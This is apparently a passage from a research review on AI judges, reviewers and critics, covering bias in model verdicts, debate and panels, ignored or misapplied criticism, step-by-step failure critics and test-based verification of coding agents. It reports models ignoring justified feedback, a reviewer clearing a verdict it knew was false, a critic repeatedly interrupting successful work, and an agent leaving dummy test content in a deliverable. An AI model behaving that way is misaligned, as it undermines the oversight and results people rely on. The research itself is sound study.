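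In one case, Claude judged two answers to a question about which link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer was a hesitant statement that there was no link between the vaccine and autism. Claude chose the wrong answer, that Wakefield had documented a link. As reviewer, Claude noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still considered the choice unbiased because the wrong answer addressed the question more directly and the judge might have picked it for that reason.

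This odd result is explained by the reviewer's instruction, which is to decide whether bias influenced the verdict and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases. The reviewer has little evidence of what influenced the verdict, since the judge gave no reasons. It can therefore identify the chosen answer as false and still clear the judge of bias. The warning avoids this problem by directing the judge to ignore citations and scholarly language while it compares the answers. Asking the reviewer whether the answer was true might also have caught more errors, but Yin and colleagues did not test that.

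Warnings were less dependable elsewhere. They improved 13 of the 21 results, worsened seven and left one unchanged. They slightly lowered the average on length and formatting. But warnings achieved about three-quarters of self-review's average gain. They also need no extra calls to the model, whereas self-review needs two. A developer could use both, which the study leaves for future work.

A reviewer that doesn't know which bias to look for is less useful. In a further test, Claude had to look for "any systematic bias" in its verdict. For order and emotional tone, this worked as well as naming the bias. For the other five biases combined, it achieved only about a fifth of the gain from naming them. Yin and colleagues call the general instruction nearly as effective, which seems too favorable. Listing all seven biases worked better than the general instruction for length and authority, but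 worse for order.

### Is bias easier to correct than faulty reasoning?

These gains seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. Yin and colleagues argue that bias is a different kind of error, because a biased judge already has the knowledge to decide fairly but doesn't use it until prompted, whereas a model that reasons badly may lack the ability it needs.

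Their own data partly support this. The tests for authority and for confident wording both draw on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Claude chose the right answer 99% of the time when the wrong one sounded certain, but 79% of the time when the wrong one included invented citations. Gemma's score dropped from 93% to 51%. The two tests may not use exactly the same questions, but the difference is large enough that the models probably knew many of the answers they got wrong in the authority test.

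The earlier study by Wang and colleagues allows a more direct check because it also gives accuracy without the cue. If a cue only stops a judge from using information it has, telling the judge to resist the cue should restore the original accuracy. The researchers tried warning the judge about the biases by name and telling it more generally to check its own reasoning for bias, both within a single call. The table gives the average accuracy of five models, in percent, on pairs of responses where a human had marked the better one and on chemistry questions.

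| Cue and test | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, response pairs | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 |
| Majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 |
| Authority, response pairs | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 |

The cue lowered accuracy substantially in two of the four tests. In both, the warning restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, as the explanation by Yin and colleagues predicts. The self-check restored all of it in one test and more than half in the other. But the self-check also raised accuracy by eight points on the chemistry questions with a claimed majority, where the cue had not lowered accuracy on average, so that gain can't come from removing bias. More careful thinking is a likelier cause. The figures are also noisy. DeepSeek-R1's chemistry score without any cue was 76% in one experiment and 91%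 in another. Neither instruction had much effect on position bias.

Extra reasoning could also explain part of self-review's success in the newer study. Yin and colleagues told the judge not to explain its first choice, then let the reviewer reason step by step. The tests for length and formatting consist of math problems, where working through the steps can reveal the right answer whether or not the first verdict was biased. Self-review helped on these tests, while warnings did not. But extra reasoning alone is not enough, at least for Claude. When the reviewer was told to look for bias in general, it also reasoned step by step, yet Claude's score on length rose by less than one point, compared with nearly five when the instruction named length. To separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of looking for bias, the researchers would need to test a judge that reasons before its first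 verdict with no mention of bias.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the reviewer was more lenient toward its own verdicts. They told Claude in one condition that the verdict was its own and in another that it came from a different model. The scores differed by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is consistent with the weak self-preference that Guey and Bougault found. The reviewer saw only which answer the judge had chosen, so the test doesn't show how Claude would treat its own written reasoning.

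The explanation holds best for cues that a judge can disregard, such as a citation or a claimed majority. Neither study shows that it holds for unequal treatment, where the model may have no fair verdict to return to.

### Judges that debate

In a debate, a second model challenges the judge and the judge may respond. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a judge score two answers and a critic respond to the scores. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. The judge then revised or kept its scores. After three rounds, the judge's final scores decided the winning answer.

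The researchers measured bias by running each debate twice, with one change to the prompt between runs. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, added a claim that most people preferred one, or asked the judges to work through the task themselves before judging. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The study covered nine pairings of judge and critic on two sets of questions.

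Consistency fell in the first round in all 72 combinations of pairing, change and question set. The average drop was about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6 to 10.0. In the test that swapped the positions of the answers, for example, consistency fell from 82% to 72% when DeepSeek-V3 debated another copy of itself. Consistency barely recovered in later rounds. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

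The debate may only have made the verdicts less stable. Suppose it makes one-fifth of them random, with both answers equally likely. The two runs would then disagree on half of those, and consistency would fall by up to 10 points with no increase in bias. An instruction to disagree could well have this effect. Unlike Lukassen and colleagues in their tests of judges, Ma and colleagues don't subtract the verdicts that change when the same prompt is run twice.

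The pattern across the four changes also suggests that debate made the judges less stable rather than mainly more susceptible to pressure, though either would make them less reliable. The drop was largest, at 9 to 13 points, when the judges had to work through the task first, an instruction that favours neither answer. It was smallest, at 3 to 6 points, for the claimed majority, which should have had a larger effect if the main problem were susceptibility to pressure.

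The researchers then used a critic with no position bias, which they made by applying PINE to an older Qwen model. PINE changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect the result. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, with a slash between the results for the two question sets.

| Judge | Alone | After three rounds with a copy of itself as critic | After three rounds with the unbiased critic |
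| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3 / 79.3 | 64.8 / 69.2 | 83.1 / 81.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4 / 82.3 | 72.7 / 69.0 | 82.1 / 78.8 |

The unbiased critic prevented most or all of the damage that debate usually caused. But compared with the judge alone, it improved results only slightly in three cases and worsened them in the fourth. For Llama, skipping the debate would have achieved much the same with less computation.

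Having one model review several independent judgements did better than an ordinary debate. Two to four models judged the answers separately, and another model either picked the best judgement or wrote its own after reading them all. Consistency was on average 1.4 points lower than with a single judge. Using two judgements was slightly worse than using a single judge, while using three or four made no detectable difference overall. When the final model wrote its own verdict from four judgements, consistency when the order of the answers was swapped improved by about 3 points.

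Adding the unbiased model to this group had little effect. When the final judge had to pick one judgement, it picked the unbiased model's less often than expected by chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge preferred more compelling explanations, which newer models may be better at writing. Unlike the critic in a debate, the unbiased model could not challenge a verdict, so it could help only if the final judge recognised its advantage.

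### Why a panel can be further from human scores

Consistency doesn't show whether a verdict is good. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with human ones for 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles. Each of six models worked both as a single judge and as a pair of judges, one strict and one lenient. The pair read each other's scores and reasons, revised four times and averaged their final scores.

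The single judge came closer to the human scores than the pair did. On a scale from 1 to 5, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.64 points for essays and 0.68 for summaries, compared with 0.94 and 0.81 for the pair. The pair also ranked the texts less accurately. For essays, its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the single judge. These figures are averages across models, and with some models, such as Gemma-3-27B on essays, the pair did as well as the single judge.

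The strict role caused most of the harm. When both judges had neutral instructions and still discussed their scores, the error was 0.73 for essays and 0.69 for summaries, almost as low as the single judge's. Scoring alone, the strict judge rated essays 0.75 points below the human average, and the lenient judge rated them 0.09 above it. The average of their scores would have been 0.33 too low, but after discussion the pair was 0.59 too low because the lenient judge had changed its scores more than the strict one.

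Song and colleagues also tested whether the judges anchored on each other's scores. When they hid the scores and left only the written reasons, the judges disagreed more and the pair's average error grew, so seeing the other judge's score was not the main problem. Agreement was not a sign of accuracy either. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a full point apart on essays, and after one round they agreed almost completely on a score well below the human one.

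Lenient instructions alone gave an even smaller error than the neutral judge, 0.58 for essays and 0.50 for summaries. Song and colleagues suspect this is because the human scores were high. The lenient judge was also slightly worse at ranking. With harsher human graders, the strict role might have had a smaller error. The study shows that discussion failed to balance a strict judge against a lenient one, but not that strictness is always wrong.

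Developers often give a bias reviewer a similar role by telling it to find faults or challenge the first verdict, as Ma and colleagues did with the critic in their experiment. A title alone can also give one model more influence. *Belief in Authority*, by Choi, Kwon and colleagues, reports that agents with expert roles swayed a discussion between AI judges more than agents whose authority came from a formal position.

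Song and colleagues tested four pairs that each combined two different models, and none beat the best single judge, Gemma-3-27B, whose error on essays was 0.53. With Gemma as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, the error was 0.75. Swapping their roles raised the error to 1.14.

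## Why does a correct warning often leave the answer wrong?

When a reviewer correctly flags an error, the primary model may keep its answer or change it to another wrong one. A reviewer that interrupts a task partway can also spoil work that would have succeeded. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a bank can't tell which failure it has if it knows only that its rankings did not improve.

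### Ignored warnings

Yang and colleagues measured how often a model acts on justified criticism. They used 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems and copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. In one set-up, a pipeline, the first copy planned a solution, the second wrote it, and the third reviewed it, either approving the answer or sending it back with comments. In the other, a group discussion, three copies worked on a shared answer. Any of them could propose a correction, and all three had to approve the answer before the group could submit it.

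Both set-ups allowed up to three attempts per problem. A checker with access to the right answer passed or failed each submission, and a failure came with a hint.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Group discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Flags that were justified (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Right answers flagged (false-rejection rate) | 22% | 51% |
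| Answers that changed after a justified flag (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Share of those changed answers that were right | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| Answers that changed after a false flag | 19.9% | 64.8% |
| Problems solved within three attempts | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The paper does not report the false-rejection rates, but they can be calculated from its other counts. The pipeline's reviewer was clearly the more precise critic, but the primary model kept its answer after two-thirds of the justified flags. Only 5.1% of those flags led to a repair, compared with 28.6% in the discussion. Ignored warnings explain a large part of that gap, but not all. If justified flags had changed answers as often in the pipeline as in the discussion, about 14% of them would have led to a repair, because the pipeline's changed answers were right only half as often as the discussion's.

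The rules of the two set-ups exaggerate the contrast. In the discussion, a proposed correction could directly replace the shared answer, which makes it closer to deciding review. In the pipeline, the comments arrived in a separate part of the prompt, and the primary model could ignore them. The reviewer's instructions also helped its precision somewhat. They required it to reject an answer whenever the feedback it received included a failed verdict, and a system that has already failed on a problem is likely to fail on it again.

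Ignoring criticism helps when the criticism is wrong. The pipeline changed its answers after 20% of false flags, and the discussion after 65%. In Tanveer's experiment, the primary model told justified rejections from false ones much better than either of these systems did. Review made 3.5% of right answers wrong in the pipeline and 6.5% in the discussion. The net gain was nearly the same, at 5.8 and 6.7 percentage points. These rates imply that 64% of the pipeline's answers were wrong before review, compared with 41% of the discussion's, so the discussion's higher final score probably came mainly from better first drafts.

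The pipeline still solved more problems than a single copy of the model with three attempts and the same kind of hints, which solved 78.8%. It is hard to credit the reviewer with much of this difference, because the pipeline also had a planner, generated eight times as much text and received more verdicts from the checker (2.19 per problem, compared with 1.69). At the pipeline's pass rates, one verdict per attempt would have averaged about 1.46 per problem, so it apparently received more than one verdict on some attempts.

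A smaller replication, with Google's Gemma 3 27B in the working roles, gives more reason for doubt. On 835 problems, the pipeline's answers changed after only 9.2% of justified flags, and fewer than 1% of those flags led to a repair. Yet the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 60.5% for the single copy and 58.7% for the discussion, where uptake was 74.2%. The planner or the extra computation must account for most of the pipeline's advantage. Yang and colleagues accept that uptake alone does not predict which design will do best.

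### Requiring a response

Requiring the primary model to acknowledge every criticism may not make it more likely to act on them. When Yang and colleagues required it to begin with the words "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted" and then give its revised answer, uptake fell from 33.6% to 20.0% (17.5% elsewhere in the paper), and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The researchers suggest that the extra sentence let the model comply easily without reconsidering its answer. Similarly, a bank that required a written reply to every flag could receive all the replies without any change to its ranking.

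Yang and colleagues also tried placing the reviewer's comments next to the current answer in the text the primary model worked from. This raised the share of problems solved slightly, to 86.3%. They describe the change as partly improving follow-through, which is true only compared with forced acknowledgement. Uptake was 24.7%, still below the ordinary pipeline's 33.6%, so better follow-through doesn't explain the extra solved problems. They raise the possibility that the model solved some problems before a justified flag became necessary.

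In the paper's example of an ignored correction, the task was to find the largest starting value for which a certain sequence stays bounded. The primary model answered 1. The reviewer correctly objected that slightly larger values also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹), but the pipeline still submitted 1. The right answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, which is very slightly larger than the reviewer's value, so accepting the correction would only have replaced one wrong answer with another.

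The objection also came in the second round of review, the last allowed per attempt, so the primary model may have had no turn left to use it. When more rounds were allowed, the pipeline solved 86.3% of the problems, so a lack of turns was at most a minor cause of the failures. The extra rounds also increased the share of falsely flagged correct answers that ended up wrong, from 8% to 18%.

### Feedback from a model that has the answer

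Better criticism helps, but only up to a point. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answer, and the full solution where one existed, before it commented on another model's mistake. A filter removed the final answer from the comments, and the other model could then try again up to ten times.

Detailed comments worked far better than a bare message that the answer was wrong. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they raised the final score of Llama 4 Maverick from about 47% to 73%. But all the models levelled off below the score they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. On AIME, even the best ended 15 to 25 points short, though this is a rough estimate because the test has only 30 problems.

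The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the remaining errors made by two versions of Claude 3.7. Depending on the test, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance" and the rest to poor feedback or other causes, such as ambiguous questions. Feedback resistance covers any failure to use clear feedback accurately, whether a model sticks to its answer or tries to follow the advice and makes a mistake. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong.

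Jiang and colleagues could not find the cause of this resistance, which had no consistent link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Having the model write 25 answers and discard any it had already tried helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Ordinary reviewers face a harder task because they don't have the correct answer to work from. The study also sent back only wrong answers, as the early self-review experiments did, so the feedback could not turn a right answer wrong.

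### From one wrong answer to another

A primary model that accepts a justified warning still has to find the right answer. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 85% of the changes made after justified warnings in the pipeline, and 69% in the discussion, led to another wrong answer. One reason is that wrong answers come mostly from problems that are hard for the model, so its next attempt is likely to fail too.

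Nilayam and colleagues call this "detection without correction" and treat it as the main weakness of systems that revise their answers. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, in debates among three copies of a model and in self-review. They counted any changed answer as a detection, whether or not the model had identified an error. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the revised answers were wrong.

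However, changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy, because the net-change formula counts only repairs and damage. The paper overlooks this when it predicts that more rounds or agents cannot improve accuracy as long as most changes end in a wrong answer. But when copies of GPT-4.1 debated AIME problems in the paper's own experiments, accuracy rose from 37% to 45% even though 84% of the changed answers were wrong. The researchers attribute much of that gain to majority voting.

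Miscorrections also can't explain the cases in which accuracy fell, because accuracy falls only if revision makes right answers wrong. Nilayam and colleagues state that fewer than 2% of all changes affected an answer that was right at first, but their results for self-review rule out that figure.

GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to 198 expert-level science questions in three runs, for a total of 594 answers. It changed 126 answers, and 43 of the new ones were right. But accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, a net loss of 12 right answers, so about 55 of the changes (44%) must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

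Some of the loss could come from second answers that the grading program could not read. The paper's figures allow for about 12 of these. Even if all 12 had been right at first, the model would still have changed 43 right answers to wrong ones, which is 34% of its changes.

Excluding the spoiled answers, GPT-4.1 changed between 71 and 83 wrong answers and got 43 of them right, or 52% to 61%. Random picks among the other three options would have been right a third of the time. On this test, the model was fairly good at correcting its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell because it changed so many right ones. The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, show the same inconsistency. About 11% of its changed answers in self-review were right, so with damage below 2% its accuracy would have risen, but it fell by 10 points.

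A bank would have to count miscorrections and damage separately. If most changes are miscorrections, the reviewer wastes money but does no harm on a test with right and wrong answers. If most are damage, the bank should stop the primary model from changing its answers so readily. Models differ a lot in how often they change their answers. In debates on hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 did so 9.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.3%.

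Replacing one wrong answer with another can do harm in a ranking, because some wrong positions are worse than others. Suppose a firm applying for a loan belongs in 25th place and the primary model puts it 30th. A justified warning then prompts a revision that puts it 60th. Both positions are wrong, but in 60th place the firm probably won't get the loan.

### When the model can test its work

Models repair their answers much more often when they can find out what is wrong by running something. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. After producing a first complete solution, the agents nearly always checked it, for example by running tests. The researchers recreated the computer's state at that point and ran the official test for the task to see whether the agent's check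 was correct.

When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. The checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those. Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76% across the ten models. On average, accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. Only 52% of the solutions that passed a check were right.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to train models to do this better. A smaller model produced a complete solution, which a stronger model then checked and repaired. Training on those checks and repairs raised the share of tasks that three small models solved by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on tasks that the stronger model had completed from start to finish helped less, probably because it taught the small models to repair the stronger model's mistakes rather than their own.

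These agents reviewed their own work, but they got external feedback from the commands they ran. Rerunning a loan file under another name would give the bank similar feedback.

### Interrupting work that was going well

A reviewer that intervenes during a task can interrupt a series of good decisions. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model to predict, at each step of an agent's work, whether the task would fail. If the predicted risk was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and had the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

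On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it would give a random step from a failing run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without the critic (before the arrow) and with it (after the arrow). The ranges cover four versions of the system, which combined the two interventions with raw or recalibrated risk scores.

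| Agent | Questions that need several facts | General assistant tasks | Simulated household tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7 to 54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9 to 14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9 to 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7 to 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 to 31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4 to 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7 to 38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2 to 16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 to 16.6 |

On the first two tests, no version of the critic improved on the agent alone. With the least harmful version, MiniMax lost about 26 points on the questions and 30 on the assistant tasks. The critic helped only in the simulated household, where the agents failed most tasks anyway. Its best gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen (*p* = 0.014), and some versions slightly lowered the other two agents' scores.

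A critic can have a high AUROC and still do all this harm, because AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold the developer chooses. If the critic gives nearly every run a high score, it can rank the failing runs above the successful ones and still flag both. In one series of 100 questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly, but when the critic was added, it intervened three times each on 78 questions. At least 36 questions must be in both groups, so the critic repeatedly interrupted Qwen on many questions it could answer by itself.

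The timing of the interventions also seems to have mattered little. When the system intervened as often as the critic but at random times, Qwen answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% alone. Moving the alarm threshold to other values between 40% and 90% did not bring the score back to 57%. A critic more than 20 times larger was no better at predicting failure, which the researchers attribute to the limited variety of its training data.

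All the traced losses came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question was which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent started a search, the search set off more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic, MiniMax gave no answer to 46% of the questions, up from 3% without it.

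The standard warning consisted only of the critic's prediction of failure and an instruction to reconsider. Like the bare challenges in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, it contained no evidence about the task. The researchers also tried explanations written by the agent's own model. These raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without the critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

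### Trying the critic on 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot in which the developer runs each task with and without the critic under the same conditions. The critic should be deployed only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even threshold, *d*/(*r* + *d*), by a safety margin. If *d* is larger than *r*, the threshold is above 50%, and they suggest running each task twice and choosing the better result.

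In the paper's own pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time on 50 household tasks. The critic repaired 12% of the failures and damaged 56% of the successes. Under the rule, a critic is worth using when the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The pilot's rate was above that, and the expected gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

The full test of 202 tasks confirmed the direction of the forecast but not its size. Qwen failed 94% of the tasks, and at that failure rate the pilot's *r* and *d* would predict a gain of 8 points. The actual gains were 1.1 to 2.8 points.

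The pilot was too small for a precise forecast. Its percentages match 150 runs, three for each task, and Qwen completed 16 of them without the critic. The critic broke nine of those 16 successes and fixed 16 of the 134 failures. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. A pilot of this size would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't show whether a gain of a few points is real.

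Developers should also measure *r* and *d* themselves rather than use the paper's values, because some of its counts are inconsistent with its results. For MiniMax, the paper lists 61 repairs and 62 cases of damage across the questions and assistant tasks. Those counts would leave the success rate almost unchanged, but the rate fell by at least 26 points on both tests.

Another recommendation is to block interventions in the first two steps. The researchers tested a stricter rule that blocked them until after the fifth step. It raised Qwen's score with the critic on the questions from 51% to 53%, but it removed the critic's benefit on the household tasks. Qwen completed 5.8% of those tasks when the late interventions were warnings, the same as without the critic, and 4.3% when they undid an action.

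### What a perfect critic could gain

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so it would do no damage and its gain would be *p* × *r*. Vasudev and colleagues put this ceiling at 4 to 8 points in two places, at 3 to 8 in a third and at 1 to 3 in their conclusion. Their data support 4 to 8, since the ceiling on the questions was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The range of 1 to 3 looks more like the gains they observed on the household tasks.

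A perfectly timed intervention would rescue only 11% to 18% of failing runs, calculated by dividing each ceiling by the agent's failure rate. Running each task twice would gain 7 to 11 points if a perfect judge picked the better result. When the researchers used their critic to pick, the score rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 2.6 for Qwen, but there were too few tasks to draw a conclusion.

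The ceiling applies to an intervention that undoes an action without explaining what was wrong with it. A critic that could identify the error might correct more runs. Jiang and colleagues got much better results from detailed comments than from a verdict alone, but the model that wrote those comments could see the correct answer.

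## When does a reviewer improve the result, and is it worth its cost?

Reviewers have done best where they could test the work instead of only reading it, and the clearest example comes from programming. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to check their work. In four, a separate reviewer ran its own tests on the finished program and reported any problems to the primary model, which then revised. In the other 13, the primary model checked itself, prompted by an instruction at the start, reminders along the way or a message at the end.

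The researchers tested the designs with seven recent models on two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, an agent solves tasks by typing commands, and in SWE-bench Verified, it must fix real bugs in open-source software. The table gives the range of average changes in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the cost without the added check.

| Type of check | Terminal tasks | Cost | Bug fixes | Cost |
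| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders while working | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90 to 1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | Up to 1.76 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.56 |
| Separate reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The best self-check nearly matched the best reviewer on bug fixes, but it cost about one and a half times the normal amount. An instruction in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to run the work before finishing gained 3 to 4 points at almost no extra cost. A developer should probably try that instruction first, as with the warnings given to AI judges beforehand.

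### Which models gained from the reviewer

Across 56 combinations of four reviewer versions, seven models and two benchmarks, the reviewer raised accuracy in 45, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in five. The largest loss was 3.4 points, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on bug fixes. Each benchmark had only about 30 tasks with three attempts each, so that loss amounts to about three attempts. Self-checks at the end lowered accuracy more often, in 27 of 112 combinations. Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse on the terminal tasks with six of the eight self-checks, but better with three of the four reviewer versions.

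The averages depend a good deal on individual models. Kimi gained 14 to 21 points on bug fixes, and without it the average gain there falls to between 2 and 5 points. Averaged over the four reviewers, DeepSeek V4-Flash gained about 3 points on terminal tasks and nothing on bug fixes. Review looks like poor value for that model, because the reviewer Qwen3.7-Plus, from Alibaba, costs twice as much as V4-Flash per word of input and four times as much per word of output.

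The same reviewer served all seven primary models and came from the same family as two of them, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. Those two had the largest average gains on the terminal tasks, so the benefit did not depend on using a different developer's model. In Tanveer's experiment, where the reviewer could only read, the cross-family reviewer produced the larger gain. A reviewer's ability to run the program may matter more than having different blind spots, but the seven-model experiment did not include a read-only reviewer to test this.

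The choice of tasks also favoured review. Zhang and colleagues wanted tasks on which results could get either better or worse, and without extra checking the models failed about 45% of the terminal tasks and 29% of the bug fixes. A more accurate primary model would have left fewer failures for a reviewer to correct.

### Why a failed test is worth more than an opinion

Under its instructions, the reviewer had to judge the program only by what it observed when running it. Reading the code and finding no problems did not count as evidence, nor did the primary model's assurance that its tests had passed. The reviewer also had to leave the program unchanged and keep its own test files in a temporary folder.

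One task was to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5, the primary model, tested its pattern and declared it finished. The reviewer then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The primary model's first rewrite failed on the same kind of line, so it kept working until the pattern found the date. If the reviewer had given only a written opinion, the primary model could easily have stopped after that first rewrite.

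A failed test also gives the primary model a way to check the reviewer. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had translated a banking program from COBOL into Python. The reviewer entered a payment larger than the payer's balance, and the Python program wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, making the file one byte too long. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the difference before changing anything, which would have exposed the objection if the reviewer had made it up.

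Some of the gain may come from sending the agent back to work. Three of the self-checks sent the primary model a message that an automated check had found its work incomplete, although no check had taken place. This message contains no more evidence than "Are you sure?", which made all ten models less accurate in the experiment by Laban and colleagues. Here the message raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points, probably because the agents could run their programs again and see what happened. On terminal tasks, the best reviewer added 9.5 points and the best of these messages added 6.0.

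Testing can also do harm. When Kimi was asked to recheck its work on one task, it ran tests that wrote dummy content into the website it was supposed to deliver, left the content there and failed the task. A correct warning can also come too late. GLM-5.2's reviewer confirmed that a program did not clean up properly after a cancelled job, but GLM-5.2 reached the 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

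Zhang and colleagues also tested giving the reviewer the primary model's full working record along with the list of changes it had made. Adding the record helped on terminal tasks, made no consistent difference on bug fixes and hurt on a third set of tasks, which consisted of 18 visual tasks such as building a playable game. On the visual tasks, human raters compared the results with and without review. The reviewed results' win rate exceeded their loss rate by 21 percentage points when the reviewer received only the changes, and by 13 points when it also received the record. The record adds 29% to 43% to the reviewer's cost on the two coding benchmarks, so the researchers recommend leaving it out.

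### Flags with and without facts

Few answers can be tested by running them, as code can, but some can be checked against reference data. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested this with four models on more than 500 chemistry and materials questions. Their reviewer, an ordinary program rather than a language model, picked out checkable statements, such as a compound's formula, and compared them with public databases. When a statement failed the check, the program sent the database value to the primary model, which answered again.

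The share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. The models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged, depending on the kind of fact. This is less impressive than it sounds because the feedback contained the right value, which the program could have inserted without the model.

However, the program flagged only 19% of the wrong formation energies (the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements), compared with 82% of the wrong formulas. The error rate for formation energies therefore fell only from 31% to 24%.

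To catch more of these errors, the researchers added a second detector that used no database. It compared eight answers from the same model and flagged a possible error when they disagreed. Recall rose from 19% to about 95%, but accuracy did not improve. Polat and colleagues say this is because the detector raised many false alarms and gave the model no value to use in the repair, so only 46% of the regenerated answers were right.

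The false alarms may explain more of this failure than the missing facts do. With Claude Sonnet 5, the detector flagged 94% of all answers and 94% of the correct ones, so it must have flagged about 94% of the wrong ones too. A flag that is equally likely on right and wrong answers doesn't help tell them apart, however high the recall. A control condition gives better evidence that facts matter. When the models criticised their own answers without any tools, they fixed 35 wrong formation energies and spoiled 55 right ones.

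A reliable error check can help without supplying the correct answer. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) connected three open models to an algebra program that checked equations as the models wrote them. If the two sides of an equation had different values, the system stopped the model, gave it both values and let it redo the step. This raised accuracy on 2,700 mathematics problems by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points and used only 6% to 7% more tokens. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers in which the program found an error and did not change on the others.

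For Qwen3-30B, the model that gained most, about 82% of the improvement came from problems that it otherwise solved in one to three of four attempts. It had little to gain on problems it always solved, and being told about an error rarely helped on those it never solved. A reminder may help a model recover a formula it has misremembered, but it can't supply one the model never learned. This fits the chemistry results, where a model that had never learned a rare compound's formula didn't produce it however many times it tried again.

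### When the flag concerns the wrong thing

A reviewer can be right about a fact that has no effect on the decision. Polat and colleagues also set 52 tasks in which the model had to use a chemical fact, for example to calculate the mass of a molecule. Checking the facts did not improve the final answers. Accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. The program mostly flagged side remarks, and in an audit of 205 flags, 203 had no bearing on the answer. The new attempts that followed also turned 8% of the right answers wrong.

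The researchers then extended the program to calculate the final quantity itself and report any mismatch. Accuracy rose to 90%, with 19 wrong answers corrected and five right answers made wrong. A bank could easily make the same mistake by checking every figure in a loan file, since the figures may all be right while the ranking still depends on the owner's address.

The reference value can also be the wrong kind. For band gaps, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity, the program at first flagged 116 of the model's answers as errors. Of these, 107 were right, because the model had given the measured value and the database held a calculated one known to be too low. A bank that used its own past approvals as the reference for fairness would have a worse version of this problem, since those approvals may be biased.

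### A test that exposes bias

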